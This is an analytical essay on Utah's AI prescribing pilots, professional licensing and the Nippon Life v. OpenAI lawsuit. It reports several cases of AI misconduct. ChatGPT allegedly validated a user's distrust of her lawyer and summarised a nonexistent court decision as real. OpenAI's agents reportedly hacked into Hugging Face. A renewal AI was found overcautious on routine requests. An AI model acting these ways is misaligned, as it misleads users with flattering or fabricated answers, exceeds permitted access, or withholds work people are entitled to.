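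A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the AI's recommendations were approved by at least one of the two doctors. This measure is generous to the AI because the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A stricter test would also have had a second doctor review some of the renewals the first had approved.

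Agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. Suppose a program simply approved everything, and that doctors would have renewed the drug in every case where they called the AI overcautious. That program would have matched the doctors' decisions in

$$0.72\times 0.91+0.28\times 0.31\approx 74\%$$

of cases. On the same count Doctronic's AI matched them in about 85%. It did better than a rubber stamp, but 91% and 97% make the difference look larger than it is.

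The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board on 25 June that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It said studies should look directly for missed problems, medication errors and wrongful refusals. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence and continued oversight by doctors. It also warned of "automation bias", in which doctors trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If that happened in phase one, it would have inflated the agreement rate.

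Even if doctors see no dangerous mistake in the first 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The random checks in phase three will also be slow to detect rare mistakes. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals in a month and makes ten dangerous mistakes, checking 5% of the renewals has a 60% chance of missing all ten, and checking 10% has a 35% chance. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal some of these mistakes, but only after the prescriptions have gone out.

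According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside security testers, who deliberately tried to make the company's AI misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs. That is a fair answer for honest patients, but patients who lie to get a drug pose a different risk, which human doctors also face.

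The public evidence was even weaker before the pilot. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, no outside experts had reviewed it, and it covered diagnosis rather than renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who is not opposed to AI prescribing, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

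Neither the board nor the state has given an error rate for renewals by doctors, so the AI could be safer or more dangerous than the system it replaces.

Doctronic's founders argue that the existing system is the greater danger. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their figure of 125,000 American deaths a year among people who do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so by these figures easier access could prevent at most about 375 deaths a year in the state. The AI would prevent fewer, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. But even a small part of that benefit would matter if serious errors are rare. The state says it does not yet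 have robust evidence of any benefit.

### Support from a consumer group

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, backed the board's request to stop the pilot on 13 May. In its letter, it makes several of the same clinical points and adds that people overseeing the AI can come to approve whatever it proposes. It also asks for records of when doctors overrule the AI, and for an end to phrases such as "AI doctor", which might lead patients to think the software has a licence.

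Public Citizen has no medical practice to protect, so its letter shows that people can oppose the pilot without a professional interest, although one of the three signatories is a doctor. The letter is less convincing when it urges the AI office to defer to the board on medical questions. The board may know more about medicine, but its members belong to the profession whose work is at stake.

### What the American Medical Association rejected and adopted

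The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, debated AI prescribing at its annual meeting in June. Its preliminary record, *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), lists three proposals. One called for laws against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. Another would have had the AMA draft such a law, and a second law to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling licences for AI "providers". The mildest accepted that an organisation might license clinical AI, provided that doctors directly supervised it.

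The committee recommended a version that kept the ban. The delegates adopted a softer version under the same title, "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". The AMA will press for laws requiring autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to operate within a team led by a doctor and at the treating doctor's direction. The AI would also have to preserve continuity of care, have auditable data on safety and effectiveness, and be subject to rules on matters such as liability. The AMA will also study how licensing AI might affect "the profession and the physician-patient relationship".

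A developer could meet the conditions on data and liability by building a better product and accepting responsibility for it. The requirement that an AI work under a doctor would still apply, however strong the evidence that the AI was safe. The AMA might argue that somebody must be accountable for each patient, but this is also the condition that would preserve doctors' authority if AI became safer than they are.

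John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that AI has enormous potential but cannot replace a doctor's judgement. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace doctors' review when insurers decide what to cover. Doctors' and patients' interests mostly coincide on coverage decisions, since both lose when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay.

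### From renewals to first prescriptions

In August Doctronic was still in phase one, but the conflict had eased. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had formed a working group. The office had also begun an independent review of the results. Doctronic hoped to add drugs to its list and said it could adjust the AI to refer fewer cases. Its contract was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the state extended it.

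On 5 October the state extended its experiment from renewals to new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health may write new prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for twelve months and, like Doctronic's, is not an endorsement.

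It is reasonable that Nolla faces fewer checks. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, which a renewal usually doesn't, but an unsuitable acne cream is much less dangerous than an unsuitable blood thinner. Still, the state had reassured the board in April that Doctronic's AI could not issue new prescriptions, and within six months another company's AI could. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget describes, had warned about a similar problem, in which a company changes an AI tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

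According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), by 9 October the experiment also included pilots with Legion Health and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Both systems employ many doctors, so Utah's medical establishment is not united against the experiment.

Elsewhere, legislators want to replace temporary waivers with permanent law. Perrone reports bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states to license AI medical services. In Congress, H.R. 238, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it. The FDA condition is stricter than anything in Utah's contracts. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency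 said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

Pennsylvania has gone to court over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists. Patients who believe they are talking to a licensed psychiatrist may trust advice they would otherwise question, and a ban on false claims protects them without stopping chatbots that make no such claims from competing. Doctronic, by contrast, must tell patients they are dealing with AI before it discusses their prescription. Utah's board objected to AI that does a doctor's work openly, so the strength of its objection depends on whether the AI does that work well enough.

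### Is it about money?

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Cicero, a pro-AI think tank started by a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wrote the template for many of the state licensing bills, so it isn't neutral either.

Doctors have little reason to fear losing income from renewals alone. Doctronic argued in its application that refill requests take up doctors' time and contribute to burnout, so doctors may be glad to lose that work, except where patients would otherwise pay for an appointment. They have more reason to worry about the precedent. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines AI taking over many routine tasks, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. Fewer doctors could then meet the same demand, and their skill would be less scarce.

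The profession has helped to keep doctors scarce before. In 1997 the AMA, fearing a surplus, joined other medical organisations in calling for fewer government-funded hospital training posts, and Congress capped the number that Medicare supports. Such limits are part of the reason for the shortage that companies like Doctronic now cite.

The AMA's recent policy is different. The committee report that covers AI also calls for faster visas for foreign doctors, a separate route to permanent residence for them and exemption from high visa fees. Foreign doctors compete with American doctors for all of their work, while Doctronic's AI competes for a small part of it, so an organisation that cared only about its members' incomes should be more willing to accept the AI than the foreign doctors.

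The AMA is much less welcoming to people without a medical degree. In June it renewed its opposition to letting specially trained nurses practise independently in veterans' hospitals, and the committee backed an amended version of a resolution titled "Physicians are not Providers". The AMA seems to object to competitors who lack the medical qualification, rather than to the number of competitors. That fits both a wish to protect the rank that the qualification gives and a sincere belief that medical training makes patients safer.

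### Nurses and pharmacists made the same claim to competence

The outcomes of earlier disputes help test that belief. When the FDA allowed pharmacists to prescribe the Covid drug Paxlovid in 2022, the AMA objected that prescribers needed to know the patient's history and monitor for side effects. Utah's board made almost the same argument about renewals.

For long-term illness, the evidence mostly goes against the doctors' position. In *Non-medical prescribing versus medical prescribing for acute and chronic disease management in primary and secondary care* (2016), Weeks and colleagues reviewed 46 studies with more than 37,000 participants. Patients did about as well on measures such as blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol when nurses or pharmacists prescribed as when doctors did. But in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen studied emergency departments in veterans'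 hospitals and found that patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days than those treated by doctors. Training seems to matter more when the diagnosis is uncertain, which is some reason to start using AI for renewals first.

Neither finding tells us whether an AI can do the work. Nurses and pharmacists have clinical training, can often see the patient and can lose their licences. The studies do suggest that the profession objects to other prescribers whether or not they turn out to be safe, which makes its objections less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors' organisations oppose 95% of unsafe changes and 85% of safe ones. If half of all proposed changes are unsafe, learning that doctors oppose one raises the probability that it is unsafe only from 50% to

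$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.85}\approx 53\%$$

A specific warning is worth much more than a general one. The comments on flecainide and blood thinners named a drug and explained how it could cause harm, so the state's experts could check the claims regardless of what they thought of the commenters.

### A board of practitioners

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, found in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) that about 85% of American licensing boards must by law have a majority of members who work in the profession they regulate. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025) she watched boards at work in Tennessee. She argues that they set high barriers for newcomers but treat dangerous members of their own profession too leniently. This can happen without corruption, because board members know how hard they worked for their own licences and find it easier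 to sympathise with a colleague than with a patient they have never met.

The AMA regards control by practitioners as an advantage. Its committee supported state licensing partly because medical boards are "comprised almost entirely of physicians". Allensworth's account suggests that a board like Utah's would resist an AI prescriber even if every member believed they were thinking only of patients.

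Utah is unusual, however, because its medical board could not block the newcomer. Officials who do not practise medicine made the decision, roughly as critics of professional self-regulation want. This prevented the board from stopping a potentially useful experiment, but it also meant that the state approved a drug list that included flecainide and a company whose terms disclaimed malpractice. The state corrected both only after public criticism. It had privately consulted several clinicians, but they had not removed flecainide. A state could avoid both obstruction by the board and errors like these by showing the board each proposal early without giving it a veto.

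### Motives the letters cannot reveal

The members wrote soon after Boyd explained the pilot to them in March. They may have acted because they now understood the clinical risks, or because they had learned how little say they had. Their complaint about consultation is strong evidence that they cared about the board's authority. Authority is close to status, but they could have wanted it in order to protect patients.

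Their request was also broader than some of their safety arguments required. They asked the state to suspend renewals of everything, including vitamins, without naming any drug in their letter. But they were probably not determined to keep AI out of medicine, since they asked only for a suspension "pending further discussion", offered to help the state find safe uses of AI, and later joined a working group with the office they had criticised.

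Doctors' concern for their rank does not easily explain why three physician assistants signed. Physician assistants gained the right to prescribe by taking on work that doctors once kept to themselves. The three may have wanted to defend a privilege they now share, or they may have agreed with the doctors about the risk. Three other board members did not sign, and it is not known whether they disagreed or were absent.

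A single letter from 11 people can't show how much each cared about patients, authority, income or rank. The letter didn't specify what error rate or liability terms the board would accept, so officials could not test the board's motives by meeting those conditions.

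## Legal advice from chatbots: the rules on who may practise law

Utah had to waive its rules before patients could renew a prescription through AI, but someone with a legal problem can ask a chatbot for advice and file what it writes in court without any waiver. American law lets people represent themselves, but it generally forbids anyone without a licence from doing legal work for others. A federal court in Chicago must now decide whether a company breaks that rule when its chatbot drafts court papers.

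### Law students with and without AI

The amount of harm the rule prevents depends partly on the quality of AI-assisted legal work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of such work. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. After about two hours of training videos, each student used GPT-4 on two tasks and no AI on the other two. The researchers graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

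| Task | Average grade without AI (out of 4) | With AI | SD of grades without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to open a lawsuit | 3.14 | 3.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 24% |
| House-painting contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Section of a staff handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 12% |

With GPT-4, only the contract improved by clearly more than chance. Students already had its terms and just had to write them out in plain English. For the memo, they had to read four court decisions and advise a company whether its product needed an allergy warning, and GPT-4 did not help.

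Choi and colleagues measured each student's baseline ability by their grades on the tasks done without AI. Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained most and the best gained little. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. Two grades are a noisy measure of ability, but the spread of grades fits the same pattern, falling by 29% on the contract and 15% on the complaint and rising on the memo. With about 30 students in each group, even the fall on the contract could be due to chance.

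*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier study of law exams, had a similar result. GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and students near the bottom of the class benefited most. However, the groups with and without AI were not well matched.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a later experiment, from 2025, in which Schwarcz and others tested two AI tools on six legal tasks. Some of the best students did worse with AI, apparently because they relied on it and stopped thinking hard. In April 2026 Schwarcz and three colleagues published another trial, with about 100 second- and third-year students, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that students who used AI early in an assignment did better on later parts, even after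 losing access to it. He also warns that using AI to revise finished analysis is risky.

The kind of help matters too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor never replied. The tool, which highlights and cites passages in the case documents, made reviewers faster and more accurate. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting probably helped because it sends readers back to the original text, which they can check themselves.

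Current models would probably do better on the memo. But the people in these trials were mostly law students, who could recognise at least some bad legal arguments, while someone with no legal training who asks a chatbot for advice may not be able to.

### From "pretenders" to corporations

Many American states once let almost anyone practise law. According to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a court paper because an unlicensed representative had signed it for a litigant. The court said the licensing law protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

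Under Illinois's Attorney Act, which still applies, anyone who practises law without a licence from the state's Supreme Court is guilty of contempt of court. Illinois courts define legal practice very broadly, to include preparing court papers and other legal documents and giving clients any advice on legal matters. People may do this work for themselves, but they need a licence to do it for someone else, even a friend.

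In the late 1800s lawyers began to face competition from companies, as more legal work took place outside court and corporations could do much of it without lawyers. In 1917 Illinois passed a second law, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. The American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorised practice in 1930, and lawyers' organisations later negotiated agreements with banks, insurers and estate agents about who could do which work. They may have spared some customers bad advice, but the agreements also divided a market between competitors.

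In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. Companies can usually sell blank forms and general guides, but not advice on one person's case. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it can both explain what a settlement is and tell a user how to get out of one.

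### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The Chicago case began with a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, who was insured through her employer. The insurer stopped paying her in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024, giving up all claims in return for a payment, and the court closed the case permanently. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen it, and he replied that she could not.

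The following account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI on 4 March. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which argued among other things that they had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason. She then added Nippon to a separate lawsuit against two other companies.

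By Nippon's count, she filed 31 papers in the old case and 58 in the new one, though one of the 58 appears twice in its lists. One of the papers cited a court decision that does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about that decision, it gave a summary as though the decision were real. Nippon says that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all the papers, but its evidence for many of them is that they look and sound like ChatGPT's writing, with features such as a scales-of-justice icon beside a heading.

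Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Nippon's own dates weaken its claim of inducement. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began asking ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January. ChatGPT therefore did not give her the idea, though it may have encouraged her and made it much easier to file so many papers.

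On 15 May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that its chatbot has no legal expertise and cannot practise law because it is not a person, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice" and noted that users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice.

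Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for presenting ChatGPT as good enough to help people in court but too mindless to give advice. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a legal textbook also helps people without understanding the law. But ChatGPT allegedly read a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer and told Dela Torre not to trust him, which is much closer to the work of an adviser than to that of a textbook.

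Nippon replied that whoever makes a tool is responsible for it, that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of the chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. This shows that OpenAI sometimes describes its models as pursuing goals, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT was trying to get Dela Torre to break a contract. Intent matters mainly for the first two claims. The licensing claim depends more on whether drafting these papers was legal practice, and whether OpenAI was the one practising.

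Nippon based the licensing claim on the Attorney Act, which legislators wrote with unlicensed individuals in mind. It did not use the 1917 law against corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. The judge could therefore decide that the Attorney Act does not cover OpenAI and leave open whether the 1917 law does. If Nippon wins the order it wants, people who use ChatGPT sensibly could lose its help along with those who misuse it.

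The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and medicine may soon have a similar one. That October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

A threat to lawyers' status is a poor explanation for Nippon's lawsuit. Nippon sells insurance, and it would have had the same legal bills if a friend of Dela Torre's had written the papers, though she had accused one of the Nippon lawyers listed on the complaint of forgery. But the rule Nippon relies on also protects lawyers from competition, so it matters why legislators adopt such rules.

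### Why states adopt licensing laws

The best evidence covers licensing in general. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) collects the dates on which states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Public protection partly explains which occupations states licensed and when. States were more likely to license complex work, or work in which mistakes have serious consequences for customers, and tended to license it earlier.

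Competition mattered too. During the mass migration from Europe, occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were more likely to become regulated. A simple comparison could mislead, because a booming state might attract immigrants and also pass more laws. The researchers therefore predicted how many immigrants each occupation in each state would receive from earlier patterns of settlement. In simplified form, the prediction is

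$$\hat M_{os}=\sum_c a_{cs}\,b_{co}\,N_c$$

where $N_c$ is the number of people arriving from country $c$, $b_{co}$ is the share of them who work in occupation $o$, and $a_{cs}$ is the share of earlier migrants from that country who had settled in state $s$. If 10,000 people arrive from a country, 2% of them are barbers and 30% of their predecessors live in Illinois, the formula predicts 60 new barbers there, whether or not Illinois is booming. These predictions matched actual immigration well before a state regulated an occupation, but less well afterwards, which suggests that regulation did shield existing workers.

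Organising also helped practitioners get their occupations regulated. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state professional association. Practitioners may have founded some associations because a law already seemed likely, so some of this increase might have happened anyway. National associations had no clear effect of their own.

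States seldom stop licensing an occupation once they have started. More than half of the milder schemes, such as certificates, eventually became full licences. Over time, licensing also spread to work where the public safety argument for it is weaker.

If professions respond to AI as they did to immigrants, those most exposed to it will ask for tighter rules, and those with strong associations will be more likely to get them. Lawyers already have a licence and well-organised associations, so they only need courts to apply existing rules to chatbots. A licence would also exclude AI more completely than it excluded immigrants, because immigrants could, at least in principle, pass the examination and join the profession, while no state offers ChatGPT a way to do so. Immigrants who joined then had a reason to defend the licence.

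But there are good reasons to doubt the analogy. Immigrant barbers had little political power, whereas AI companies can afford lobbyists and have many users who would notice a ban. Lawyers also use AI themselves, and a lawyer who drafts contracts a third faster with it has no reason to want it banned. It is in their interest to keep the tool but stop clients from using it without a lawyer, which would be harder to enforce than a ban on unlicensed barbers because anyone can consult a chatbot in private. The evidence on immigrants is also a century old. In recent decades, party control of a state and the political leanings of its legislators have become better predictors of when it adopts a licence, so pressure from incumbents may now matter less.

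### A chatbot or nothing

For people who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, so even advice clearly worse than a lawyer's could leave them better off. The licensing rule is based on comparing unlicensed advisers with licensed ones, which is the wrong comparison for anyone who was never going to hire a lawyer.

Legal skill is also partly positional. A clear will is useful whatever other people's wills are like, but the outcome of a lawsuit depends a lot on how good the other side's lawyer is. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes a thought experiment by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would have an unfair advantage even when he was wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer. An insurer usually has lawyers already, so giving AI to a claimant without a lawyer should narrow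 the gap. If the insurer's lawyers use AI too, some of the gap may reopen.

Bad advice, however, also harms people who never chose the adviser. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Some of these filings are surely good, and detectors make mistakes. But an opponent's lawyer and a judge must still spend time answering a plausible document full of errors. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* makes the same point about companies. If Nippon's figure of $300,000 is accurate, Dela Torre's filings cost it about $3,400 each, while each additional motion cost her almost nothing to produce.

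Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with good cases and 100 with hopeless ones start using a chatbot. Twenty more of the first group win, and 40 more of the second group file a motion. At $3,400 a motion, opponents spend an extra $136,000, or $6,800 for each additional person who rightly wins. That is a low price if the winners keep their homes but a high one if they recover $500. A better chatbot would help more people with good cases win and lead fewer people with hopeless ones to file, as long as it told people when they had no case. Dela Torre's lawyer told her that she had no case, but ChatGPT allegedly helped her to disregard his advice.

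Courts can also act directly against bad filings, whoever drafted them. They can fine litigants who invent citations, or require someone who files dozens of hopeless motions to ask permission before filing another. These measures leave careful users alone, but fines do little to deter people who can't pay them, and the opponent still has to answer the first few motions. AI may also lower the courts' own costs, as it did for the people reviewing debt cases.

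Some states have loosened the rules. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, where approved companies reported data on harm to customers. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and it licenses paraprofessionals to do some legal work. A supervised test of chatbots could measure how often their users win, lose or file something hopeless. Neither side in the Chicago dispute has shown this.

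The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would go further and replace occupational licences in general with competing private certificates. A certificate could help a customer choose a good chatbot, but it would do less for the customer's opponent, who has no say in the choice. New York legislators have considered a rule narrower than a licensing requirement. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, their bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

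Lawyers' organisations have mostly addressed how lawyers use AI. A committee of the New York City Bar Association concluded that AI "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", as Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports. The New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. The guidelines cover both fees and chatbots that deal directly with the public. They say lawyers should not charge clients for time saved by AI or spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

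Under this guidance, clients who pay by the hour get the savings from AI. At $300 an hour, a contract that took ten hours cost $3,000. If AI saves 32% of the time, as it did for students in Minnesota, the contract costs $2,040. The guidance is some evidence that the association cares about more than its members' income, although billing for hours nobody worked is dishonest with or without AI, and lawyers can still charge a fixed fee, raise their hourly rate or take on more clients. Lower fees would also help some people who now have only a chatbot.

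### When the law requires a human

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists five ways the law reserves work for people, including licences.

| What the law reserves for a person | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | A court upheld North Carolina's surveying licence against drone operators who sold maps and models |
| Being there | American freight trains must have two crew members |
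| Making the decision | A doctor makes the final diagnosis, even if AI has summarised the evidence |
| Controlling the machine | Airliners need a pilot and co-pilot, even when automated systems do most of the flying |
| Taking responsibility | Company officers certify regulatory filings |

Legislators are adding more rules that require human involvement. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts, and in the past year seven states required human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or payment. Rinehart argues that more intelligence will not transform an industry where the law requires a person. He asks, for example, what use a superintelligent lawyer would be if a human lawyer must file the motion. That is an obstacle for companies, which generally need a lawyer in court, but Dela Torre filed her papers herself, and the law in her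 cases did not require the person filing to be skilled.

The strongest reason for such rules is accountability. A court can fine a lawyer who signs a false statement, and the profession can take away their licence, so lawyers have good reason to check what they sign. A second person may also catch an error or take over in an emergency, as a co-pilot can. Someone refused cover by an insurer may reasonably want a person to hear their appeal, even if that person is no more accurate than an AI.

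The objections to rules requiring a lawyer's approval are that a human who must approve everything may check very little, and that the cost can be high. Suppose an AI drafts a good contract for $1, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour must spend ten minutes approving it. The approval costs $50, or 98% of the total price. The client is paying for skill if the lawyer catches serious mistakes, but for the licence if the lawyer never changes anything. The licence keeps its price because few people hold one, however little the skill behind it now adds.

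Each rule therefore needs its own evidence. European railways run freight trains with one crew member, so regulators could compare accident rates. Courts could count the false citations in AI-drafted papers that a lawyer had approved and in similar papers that no lawyer had seen. It is hard to think of a comparable safety test for Rhode Island's checkout rule, which is most likely meant to protect jobs. That may be a good enough reason for the rule, but legislators who support it on those grounds should defend it as a jobs policy.
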